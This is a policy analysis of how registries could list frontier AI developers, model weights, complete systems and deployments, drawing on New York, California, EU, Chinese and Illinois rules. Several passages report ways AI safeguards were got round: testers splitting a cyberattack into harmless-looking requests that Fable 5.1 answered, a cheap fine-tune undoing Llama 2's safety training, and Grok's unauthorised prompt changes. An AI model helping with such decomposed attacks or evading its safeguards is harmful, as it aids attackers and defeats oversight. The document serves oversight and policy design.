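New York largely lets the developer decide when a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new public report. The Act, as reproduced by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it makes that decision. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, takes the same approach, and a registry of weights could use the same test to decide when a modified model needs a new entry.

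A developer can write a test that suits its own methods and covers changes in behaviour that a compute figure would miss. It also has to follow that test. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with the framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. But because tests can differ, two developers could make the same change and only one would report it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they apply.

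The GPT-4o update shows how this could go wrong even with an honest developer. OpenAI's automated tests and its trials with a sample of users looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. If registration had depended on the developer's own expectations, the update would probably not have received a new entry until after users complained. The one-third rule would not have applied either, since OpenAI was modifying its own model.

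#### Filing only the most capable members

McKernon and colleagues wanted to avoid many near-identical entries. They note that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and that the label covered at least fifty by 2024. Their precedent is the FDA's practice of accepting a single registration for medicines with the same active ingredient in different strengths, but not for medicines that enter the body by different routes.

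Under McKernon and colleagues' design, a family's entry describes its most capable member by each of several measures: size, total compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous abilities. A new version needs a full filing if it exceeds the previous best by a set margin (they suggest 20 per cent). Otherwise the developer reports only the new version's name. Families also expire, though the period is given as three years in one place and two in another.

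Under the proposal, every model in a family must meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one, including its security standards, and all must be equally open or closed. This is meant to discourage developers from putting all their models into one family to save work. A developer with one very capable model and many modest ones would have a reason to separate them.

The 20 per cent margin needs tighter wording. If each version is compared with the one before, a developer could raise training compute by 19 per cent four times, doubling the total (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0), without a second full filing. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full filing would prevent this. The measures are also a problem, because a compressed or small distilled model never exceeds its family in size, however capable it is. McKernon and colleagues would prefer to compare abilities directly once reliable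 tests exist.

A name alone would also do little to help someone identify an unknown file. The easiest improvement is to require the file's hash and its parent's hash along with the name. Developers could submit these automatically for every set of weights they deploy, and write a full report only when a version passes the margin or behaves differently in tests. Deciding which files need an identifier would then no longer require deciding which changes are important, which is much harder.

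### Open weights and the New York threshold

Whether weights count as a frontier model in New York can depend on who trained them. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and later trains it further with 3×10^25. The New York State Senate text counts both amounts, and the total of 1.1×10^26 is above the 10^26 threshold, so the model is now a frontier model.

Now suppose one company publishes the weights after the first 8×10^25 operations, and an unconnected company downloads them and performs the remaining 3×10^25. The final weights could be identical to those in the previous case. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26 operations. On this reading, nobody has to report the model, even though it is a frontier model.

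The alternative is to treat the outsider as having used the whole 1.1×10^26, since the Act's technical definition includes the original run. This would close the gap but make the law extremely broad. If a bank with more than $500 million in revenue downloaded a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tuned it slightly to answer customers' questions, the bank would become a large frontier developer and would have to register and publish a safety framework. The legislature probably did not intend that, and the words "the person has used" favour the narrower reading. A court or the state's AI office would have to settle the question.

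*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* also proposes leaving out the compute behind open models that others have released, because the figures are often impossible to find and anyone can already obtain an open model's abilities for free. It would make an exception if the same developer released the model recently, for instance within six months, so that a company could not publish a half-trained model and then leave that compute out of the count. It also suggests that regulators may want a special rule for further training of models already above a threshold, as California's vetoed SB 1047 had.

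The EU would treat the outsider in this example differently. The threshold is a third of 8×10^25, or about 2.7×10^25. A modification of 3×10^25 exceeds it, so the outsider would have to notify the Commission if it put the model on the EU market. A registry of weights could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring whoever produced the final files to submit an entry that lists the compute of each step separately.

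### Weights in international agreements

If governments agreed to limit the training of very capable AI, each would want to check that the others were complying. Proposals for such checks usually start with training runs and the weights they produce. A frontier run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which makes it hard to hide, and it leaves checkpoints and logs that inspectors can examine later. A limit on training also takes effect before there are weights to steal or copy. Deployments are far more numerous and can change within hours, and their records contain users' private conversations.

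Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that software built into AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve. Developers would keep a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, to show how they had produced the weights in those snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

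Inspectors could check part of a training run by starting from one checkpoint, training with the declared data and settings, and seeing whether they reach the next. Different chips round numbers differently, so the result might not match bit for bit, and inspectors would have to compare the weights within a tolerance instead of relying on hashes. Hashes are useful earlier in the process, because a country that has handed over a checkpoint's hash can keep the weights secret but cannot later show inspectors a less dangerous model and claim it was the one it trained.

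Shavit's scheme is meant for large training runs and would miss some important changes to a model. The $200 fine-tune that undid Llama 2's safety training ran on a single processor, and occasional snapshots from large clusters of chips would be very unlikely to record it.

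## Registering the complete system

A hash can confirm that a weight file has not changed, but a developer can make the assistant built on that file more capable or less safe without touching the weights. A registry of systems would therefore list each combination of weights and the parts around them. An entry should name seven parts:

| Part | What the entry would record |
|---|---|
| Weights | the hash of every model in the system, including any that act as filters |
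| System prompt | the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text |
| Scaffold | the name and version of the software |
| Tools and permissions | what the model can operate, such as a web browser, and what it may do without a person's approval |
| Safeguards | each filter and access rule, its settings, and the users it applies to |
| Routing | the rule that decides which model answers which request |
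| Computing limit | the most computing the system may spend on a request |

Most of these parts are text or software, so a developer could hash them as it hashes weights and keep the contents secret. But an official can't tell what a prompt or filter does from its hash, so the entry would also need a description of each.

### The scaffold and the computing limit

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model on the same set of games with two different harnesses, which are scaffolds for running tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gave the two scores as 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

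In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computing the model spends on reasoning. ARC Prize published the results for every level:

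| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness added about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness but very little in the other. An official who knew only the weights and effort setting could not have predicted the score.

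Leaving out the harness has misled readers. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores.

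These are games with fixed rules and goals, and a better scaffold might add much less to, for example, a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. But the results are enough to show that a registry entry listing a model's capabilities should also name the scaffold.

The computing limit also needs careful wording, because a scaffold can start many copies of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes a scaffold in which a lead agent can start any number of other agents, each with up to a million tokens. In a test of rebuilding computer programs, this scaffold achieved a higher final score than a single agent. A limit on each request would not have limited the total computing used, so the entry should also record how many copies can work on one task.

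Users can often choose the reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the default as high in the company's coding tool and medium in its chat service. If each of the six levels in ARC Prize's table counted as a separate system, the hypothetical developer's 24 systems would become 144. It makes more sense for the registry to record the default and the highest level available.

### One set of weights under two names

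Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and Mythos, with looser safeguards, to vetted organisations working in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Fable's cybersecurity safeguard first screens every conversation with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal calculations. If the probe flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model helps decide whether to block it. When a conversation is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most of Anthropic's products.

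With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks on a version of Firefox's code in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic did not report Fable's cybersecurity test results, because the safeguards consistently triggered and Fable's performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. A registry of weights would list both products under one hash and would not show this difference.

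Fable also illustrates why the entry should include routing. Blocked requests about biology go to a third model, Claude Opus 5, so a user of Fable may receive answers from three sets of weights. Opus 5 was the only substitute in one set of coding tests, where it completed at least one step in 72 per cent of runs but under 1 per cent of all steps. Anthropic audited Fable's behaviour with substitution switched on and found slightly worse results on several measures, because the substitutes were less well aligned.

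The system prompt also affects how safely a model responds. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, with the usual filters off. The share of harmless answers rose from 94.67 per cent without a system prompt to 99.53 per cent with a nearly final version of the chat service's prompt. In longer conversations about child safety, the share that the model handled appropriately rose from 84 per cent to 100 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from zero to 0.34 per cent.

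Tools help with some tasks and not others. Fable scored 42.6 per cent at reading specialised charts without tools, and 86.2 per cent when it could run code and crop images. On a test of long professional documents, it scored about 85 per cent with or without tools. The entry should therefore list the system's specific tools, not just record whether it has any.

Even a precise product name does not identify a configuration. In some of the system card's tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with no safeguards, and in another it means the model with every filter except the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic explains which one it means each time, but a registry entry with only the name would lose that information.

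Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic has updated the biology filters on Fable 5, the previous version, so that they block far fewer harmless questions than at launch. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation in a way that could help someone copy the model's abilities. Existing customers can still make these edits for now, so two customers can use the same model on the same day under different access rules.

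### Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt in the early hours of 14 May. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

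On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code around the model had reactivated old instructions the night before, and it was live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the instructions responsible, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

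This is xAI's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. She thinks Grok's training probably played a part too. A model with different training may well have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. The incident is still good evidence that instructions can change a system's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the weights played no part.

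The two incidents suggest that an entry should cover all the text that reaches the model, because surrounding code can add instructions that are missing from the main prompt file. A developer can't file a change it doesn't know about, so software should also regularly hash the instructions in use and compare the result with the entry. This check could have revealed the May change without anyone reporting it.

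### How often to file

If each of the hypothetical developer's 24 systems changes once a month, exact registration requires 24 × 12 = 288 filings a year on top of the original entries. Weekly changes would require 1,248. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that developers constantly re-scaffold their models is therefore serious for this kind of registry.

Part of the burden is repetition, since one update to a filter shared by all 24 systems produces 24 nearly identical filings. A registry could give the filter its own record and let each system's entry refer to it. Monthly updates to the filter would then require 12 filings a year instead of 288.

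There are three main ways to decide which changes to register. To compare them, suppose that each system changes twelve times a year. Ten of the changes affect only the prompt or the code around the model, two affect the tools or safeguards, and one of the twelve falls outside an approved range.

| Rule | Filings a year after the first entries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register every change | 288 | officials can't easily find the important changes |
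| Register only named major parts | 48 | a small change to the instructions can matter a great deal |
| Register an approved range | 24 | someone has to define and test the range |

Registering every change is feasible if each filing is only a new hash, which software can send automatically. It takes much more work if each filing also needs a written description and new safety tests. Requiring developers to file before making a change could even be harmful. xAI, for example, would have had to leave the faulty instructions running while it prepared the paperwork. Developers should make urgent fixes first and file afterwards.

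Registering only major parts, such as weights, tools, safeguards and routing, removes most of the filing work. But both of xAI's explanations for Grok's behaviour involve changes that this rule would leave out. Registering the system prompt as well would largely fix this, but it would bring back many of the filings the rule was meant to avoid.

Under an approved range, the entry sets limits and the developer can change anything within them without filing. The hypothetical developer might register a system with these limits:

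- the model is one of two named checkpoints, in formats the developer has tested, since compression can change behaviour;
- reasoning effort can go up to a stated maximum, with no more than five copies working on one task;
- the tools come from a fixed list, and none can send money or publish anything without a person's approval;
- the filters are at least as strict as a stated setting;
- the prompt can change freely as long as the system still passes a fixed set of tests.

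#### The medical-device precedent

US law already allows something similar for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers want to keep improving. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

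FDA guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays of adults. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version, provided that version still finds at least a stated share of fractures in a fixed set of test images. The company would then record the results. Using the software on children would be a different purpose, so the company would need to go back to the FDA.

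The limits are best defined by test results. A list of forbidden words could not keep a system prompt safe, because a harmful instruction can look harmless, as an instruction to be engaging does. Requiring a fixed set of hostile conversations to be run after each change is more likely to catch the problem.

However, fracture software has one job and doctors can check its answers, while a general assistant has thousands of uses, so any set of tests will miss some of them. Testing only the ends of a range of settings isn't enough either, because results may not change smoothly between them. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort but only 17.5 per cent with low effort. Parts can also interact, as the harness and reasoning effort did, so the developer would have to test the riskiest combinations.

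Approval would also bring the registry closer to a licence, and McKernon and colleagues thought AI safety tests were too immature for that. In a more modest version, the developer would declare its own range, give the regulator the tests behind it, and file whenever it goes outside that range. The regulator could challenge a range that was too wide. In either version, the developer should keep a dated log of its exact settings, because the range alone doesn't show which ones were in use on a given day.

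A range of this kind seems the best of the three for systems that change often. A registry could start with declared ranges and move to approved ranges in areas where tests become reliable.

### When a customer builds the scaffold

Developers don't build every system that uses their models. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, claims that its scaffold enabled Claude Opus 5 to score 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with a previous score of 30.16 per cent. The two scores may not come from the same set of games. Even so, the model's developer can't list the capabilities of a scaffold that someone else built and may never have shown to them.

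Customers can also combine models. In its system card, Anthropic says outside testers from Trajectory Labs split attacks on software into harmless-looking requests that Fable 5.1 would answer. In four sessions they obtained a working attack, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well unaided. Still, only an entry for the testers' combined system would have listed both models.

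The EU's AI Act is a sensible starting point for deciding who files. Its definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. A customer that builds a product around someone else's model can therefore be the provider of that product.

A frontier registry would be better off dividing the work by who controls each part. If the customer reaches the model over the internet, the developer knows the weights, the routing, its own filters and the highest computing limit, while the customer knows its own instructions, scaffold, tools and permissions. The customer could cite the developer's entry for everything it can't see, and the developer would have to tell customers when that entry changed. A customer that downloads open weights and runs them itself controls all seven parts,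 so it should file the whole entry.

This could still require filings from thousands of businesses that have done little more than write a short prompt. The approved range also helps here. If the developer's entry covers ordinary customer instructions and a list of common tools, a customer that stays within those limits doesn't need to file. A customer would need to file if it gave the model control of a power station or removed a required approval step. A company that only publishes scaffold software would not file, because it is not running a system.

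### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU has already chosen to list systems in one of its registries. The European Commission's *Article 71* sets out a database of AI systems for high-risk uses, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. The public will be able to search most of the database. The provider registers both itself and the system, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act registration obligations* (2025).

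In practice, a named product with an intended purpose counts as one system in the database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that identifies it, and the provider must keep this information up to date. The reference could be a version number or a hash, but the rules do not require a hash of the weights. The Act's broad definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer outputs from inputs, also does not settle whether two safeguard settings make two systems.

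Suppose a recruitment company builds a tool for screening job applicants on one of the hypothetical developer's 24 systems and sells it under its own name. The recruitment company would file an entry for the tool. The developer's general-purpose assistant would not need an entry just for being powerful, because registration depends on the use. If the developer offered all 24 systems under one trade name for a single high-risk purpose, they could plausibly share one entry.

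The Act also contains a version of an approved range. A high-risk system needs a new compliance assessment after a "substantial modification". But if the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

One system's entry can serve many users. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, public authorities register themselves in the database and select the system they plan to use, and other deployers may do the same voluntarily.

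It may be some time before there are enough entries to show how providers count their systems. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in August 2026 that registration seemed to have been delayed to the second half of 2027. It also noted that the amending law had not postponed the separate article containing the duty to register, so the original deadline of 2 August 2026 could still apply.

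## Registering each deployment

The entry for a system lists its parts, but not who is using it or for what. The hypothetical developer's looser safeguards might be acceptable in a university laboratory and reckless in an app for children, although the system is the same in both places. A registry of deployments would have an entry for each use, so its designer has to decide what counts as one. People use the word "deployment" for at least seven things:

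- a public service, such as the developer's own chat app;
- a sales channel, such as a cloud company's marketplace;
- a customer's application, such as the insurer's assistant for its claims handlers;
- internal use by the developer's own staff;
- access that the developer gives to an outside tester;
- a copy of published weights that a business runs on its own servers;
- a single running agent, which may exist for only a few minutes.

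A single sales channel might supply 1,000 customers' applications, and each application might start hundreds of agents a day. The hypothetical developer's 120 deployments are channels, so a registry that listed applications or agents would be far longer.

China's rules on generative AI and the definition in New York's RAISE Act each catch some of these and miss others:

| Meaning of "deployment" | China's filing and registration | New York's "deploy" |
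|---|---|---|
| Public service | yes, if it could influence public opinion | yes |
| Sales channel | only as part of a public service | yes |
| Customer's application | yes, on the same test as a public service | only the developer's supply of the model |
| Internal use | no | no |
| Outside tester's access | no | no, if the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| Privately hosted copy of open weights | only if it serves the public | only the original release |
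| Single running agent | no | no |

### China's filing system

China already lists many of the deployments that reach its public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures, cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and any use not offered to that public. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, explains that regulators made this exclusion explicit after public comments on a draft. The exclusion spared developers much of the paperwork during research and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

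A company that never deals with the public directly may still be a provider under the Measures. The definition, which Han Kun (2023) quotes in a separate note, includes anyone who supplies the service through an API, a connection that lets one company's software call another's.

A provider has to file only if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of compute. A modest model behind a popular chatbot therefore needs an entry, while a much more capable model that a company keeps for its own staff does not. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the Measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content. The test suits that purpose, but it would be a poor trigger for a registry focused on dangerous capabilities.

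The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* sets out two routes onto the lists for local companies. A provider with its own model assesses the security of its service and applies for filing through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the request to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A provider whose application directly calls an already filed model only needs to register that application with the local regulator. This lighter route makes sense because officials have already examined the underlying model.

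Older rules require a separate filing for the algorithm. Within ten working days of launch, a provider must report the form of its service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and the results of a self-assessment. According to Han Kun, if a service generates synthetic media, both the company offering it and the company supplying the technology must file. One chatbot can therefore appear in several official records under different companies' names.

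#### From the screen to the filed model

The most useful part of the Chinese system for outsiders is the requirement that applications already online show the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on the product page. This requirement appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Beijing's regulator also reminds providers to label the content their applications generate.

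If the insurer offered its assistant to the public in China, a customer could look up the model's number in the public list and find the company behind it, but she could not find out which weights the assistant was using. DataGuidance's *China* describes the list as including the model's name, the company that filed it, the territory and a number. The provider could replace the weights without changing any of these.

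A product may also display several filing numbers. Since 29 September 2026, the Chinese regulatory records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models have listed three, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). One belongs to Apple's service, Apple Intelligence, and the other two to models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The list shows iPhone owners which models the phone may use, but not which one produced a particular answer.

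Apple's case also suggests that the type of device can matter. The service's July 2026 filing listed its use as Apple phones. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that in November Shanghai's regulator announced a registration for tablets and laptops.

#### What the Chinese counts measure

China's lists are growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and the CAC's notices give the later ones:

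| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulators added 446 services and 330 applications in 2025, and 497 services and 520 applications in the first ten months of 2026. Applications will probably outnumber services before long, since any number of them can call the same filed model.

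ABC Color points out that these figures are not counts of models or companies. They are also a poor count of deployments. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, and 955 applications seems very few for a market of that size. The rules exclude internal tools and public ones that could not sway opinion. Some providers may also not have registered.

The notice of 20 November mentions only one service whose filed information changed in September and October. If each of the 1,112 services on the list at the end of August had one important update a year, about 185 would fall in any two months. The most likely explanation is that most updates don't affect the information on file. A deployment registry can therefore look accurate for a long time while the systems behind its entries change.

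Under the Chinese approach, the hypothetical developer could file its 120 deployments as a single service, because the public fields do not distinguish checkpoints, formats or channels. But if 100 customers each built a public chatbot on the model, they would add 100 registrations, so the length of the list would depend much more on the developer's customers than on the developer.

### A fuller entry

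A form that Peking University uses for AI projects on campus, Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), is a better guide to what a deployment entry could contain. Its fields include:

- the person responsible, with a telephone number;
- where the system runs: on the university's servers, or in a public cloud in China or abroad;
- how people reach it, such as through an app, a web page or an API;
- who may use it: only its developers, one department, the whole university or the public;
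- whether the users include minors, and roughly how many users there will be;
- what it is for, with medicine, finance, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure among the choices;
- the base model, whether it came from a commercial supplier or as free open weights, and its filing number if it has one.

The university also asks about projects that only a department or the developers can use, which the national rules leave out. It can do this easily because it already has authority over the people filling in the form. A government would have to rely on companies to report tools that outsiders cannot see.

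The deployer should file the entry, since it knows most of these facts, and it should cite the entry for the system it uses instead of describing the model again. The deployer needs to give only a rough range for the number of users, as on the university's form, because an exact number would be out of date within days.

### Public bodies in the EU

Public authorities are the only deployers that the EU requires to register. They must do so in its database before using a system for most of the AI Act's high-risk purposes. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority may not use it.

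Annex VIII of the Act requires only a short entry from the authority. It gives the authority's contact details, the name of the person filing, a link to the provider's entry for the system, and a summary of the assessment of effects on people's fundamental rights. Where the law requires a data protection assessment, the entry summarizes that too. Police and border agencies file in a section that the public cannot see.

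Suppose 300 city governments and 2,000 private employers use the same tool for screening job applicants. The database would have one entry for the tool and 300 for the cities, while the private employers could register if they wished. This makes sense if the aim is to let citizens see how the state uses AI. But an official who needed to warn everyone using a faulty tool would reach only the cities through the database, and would have to ask the provider who its other customers were.

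The rule also depends on purpose. A city that used a frontier model only to summarise reports would have no entry, however capable the model was. If an employee began using the same model to rank job applicants, the city would have to register a new use, even though it had not bought or installed anything. Deployment entries can go out of date because a user decides to use the model differently, and neither a hash nor a log of system changes would show this.

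### New York's definition of "deploy"

A legislature setting up a deployment registry might well borrow the definition of "deploy" in the RAISE Act, which uses the term mainly to decide when a developer must publish a report on a new model. In the New York State Senate text, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This would cover offering the model through the developer's chat app or API, and publishing its weights.

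The definition covers access to the model but not what the third party then does with it. When the developer sells the insurer access, it deploys the model. If the insurer later connects the model to its payment system, the Act would not require the insurer to report the change, because the insurer is not a frontier developer. The Act defines "affiliate" but not "third party", so it does not settle whether a developer deploys a model by giving it to a sister company.

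The definition excludes access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This exclusion makes sense because a developer that had to publish a full report before letting an outside laboratory test for dangerous abilities might delay the testing until release.

The primary purpose is hard to prove. A developer could give 50 businesses early access for six months to use the model for ordinary work and send in comments. The developer might call this an evaluation, and an official would find it hard to disagree. Testers may also receive a version with weaker safeguards than the public one, so the exclusion could hide some of the riskiest access. A registry could deal with this by requiring a short confidential entry for each outside tester, listing the system, the safeguard setting and the start and end dates of access.

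#### Internal use

The Act deals with internal use through the confidential risk summaries that large developers normally send every quarter. A developer can use another reasonable schedule if the state's AI office agrees. The summaries are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use.

A summary of risk differs from a list of deployments because it might explain that the developer's model could evade monitoring but leave out which teams use the model, what tools it has or how many copies are running. The Act doesn't require those details.

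Suppose the hypothetical developer, which has 120 deployments, also uses an unreleased fifth checkpoint in three internal tools, lends it to six outside testers and sells access to its released models to 200 businesses that build their own applications. A registry based on New York's definition would still list at most 120 deployments. It would omit the fifth checkpoint until the developer released it, even if the checkpoint caused an incident during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It would also omit copies that other people made of any published weights.

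Other wording in the Act would work better. Its registration duty applies to a company that develops, deploys or "operates" a frontier model, and its safety-framework rules refer to a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. A deployment registry could require an entry when extensive internal use begins. The Act defines neither word, so the rule would need a measurable test, such as how many staff have access to the model or whether it may act on the company's systems without approval.

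### Identifiers for running agents

An entry for an internal platform or a customer's application still doesn't identify the agent that sent a particular email. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as one chat session. Chan and colleagues compare this with aircraft, where an investigator may need information about all Boeing 747s or about one particular plane. People who deal with an instance could use its identifier to check its safety certification, for example, or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted for systems that could have a large effect on the world, such as those that make payments or contact people.

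Hadfield considers the problem from the courts' perspective. In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator needed the user to enter a name and card details for every purchase, so the seller knew who was buying. Developers want agents to work for days without this supervision. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested testing whether an agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million by trading on a retail website. Such an agent would have to sign contracts with suppliers, and perhaps hire people, without its user taking part.

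Hadfield cites company registration as a precedent for registering agents, and she wants agents to have identification that is "public, durable, and traceable". The contents of each entry would depend on who is liable. If the law holds the user or the developer responsible, the entry would have to name that person or company. If legislators instead let agents own property and be sued directly, the entry would have to record the agent's assets, and the agent would need money or insurance to pay claims.

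Private identification schemes could handle part of this, but Hadfield argues that they bind only the people who have joined them. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot, for instance, has not agreed to any such scheme. Hadfield also proposes that buyers of models have a duty to check registration, and she would extend that duty to agents.

Neither proposal would work if someone had to fill in a form for every agent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent ran for an hour on average, the platform would start 720,000 a day. At one minute per form, filling in the forms for that platform alone would take 1,500 clerks working eight-hour days. By comparison, China's two lists together had 2,200 entries at the end of October 2026.

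The software that starts an agent therefore has to issue the identifier too. One way to do this uses digital signatures:

1. The deployer registers once. It keeps a secret key, which is a long number used for signing, and gives the registry a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. When an agent starts, the deployer's software creates an identifier containing the deployer's registration number, the system's entry, the start time and an expiry time. If another agent started this one, it adds that agent's identifier.
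3. The software signs the identifier with the secret key.
4. A supplier that receives an order from the agent looks up the public key and checks the signature. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no official.
5. The deployer keeps a log that connects each identifier to the user and the task.

The registry would then hold one entry for the deployer, or one for each of its platforms, and the 720,000 daily identifiers would stay in the deployer's logs. The scheme provides the durable record that Hadfield wants even though most agents are short-lived, because the registered company can still receive legal papers after an agent has stopped. The law would have to set how long deployers keep their logs, since a dispute over a contract can begin years after the agent signed it.

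These identifiers also create a privacy risk. If an agent showed the same one to a pharmacy and a bank, the two companies could combine what they knew about its user. The software could instead give the agent a different identifier for each company, and only the deployer's log would connect the identifiers.

Agents without identifiers are the harder problem. Someone who downloads open weights can run an agent without one, and a thief can remove the software that issues identifiers. Hadfield's duty to check would make it difficult for such an agent to open a bank account or buy from a law-abiding supplier. It would do much less against an agent that breaks into a computer, because the victim cannot ask for identification first. There may also be no outside business to check agents inside a developer's own network, so the platform itself should block any agent without an identifier from starting.

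## What auditors can check under each choice

Auditors compare the claims in a registry entry with evidence. If the entry names only a company, they can check how the company behaves. If it describes weights, a system or a deployment, they can also test the technology, given enough access.

### Checking the company's conduct

Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York have no such rule, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Illinois will also have its own list of these developers, who must file a disclosure statement from January 2027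 and renew it annually.

When a registry lists developers, the auditor mainly checks each developer against its own published safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every checkpoint for dangerous biological knowledge and to have a senior manager approve the results before release. If it released four checkpoints that year, the auditor would ask for the test report and approval for each one and compare their dates with the release dates. She would also interview the staff who ran the tests and find out whether the manager could in practice have stopped a release. If one approval came a week late, she would report the deviation, the company's explanation and her recommendation.

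The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text from before final passage, sets out the auditor's access. She may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require her to read the materials on its premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays her, which gives her some reason to be lenient.

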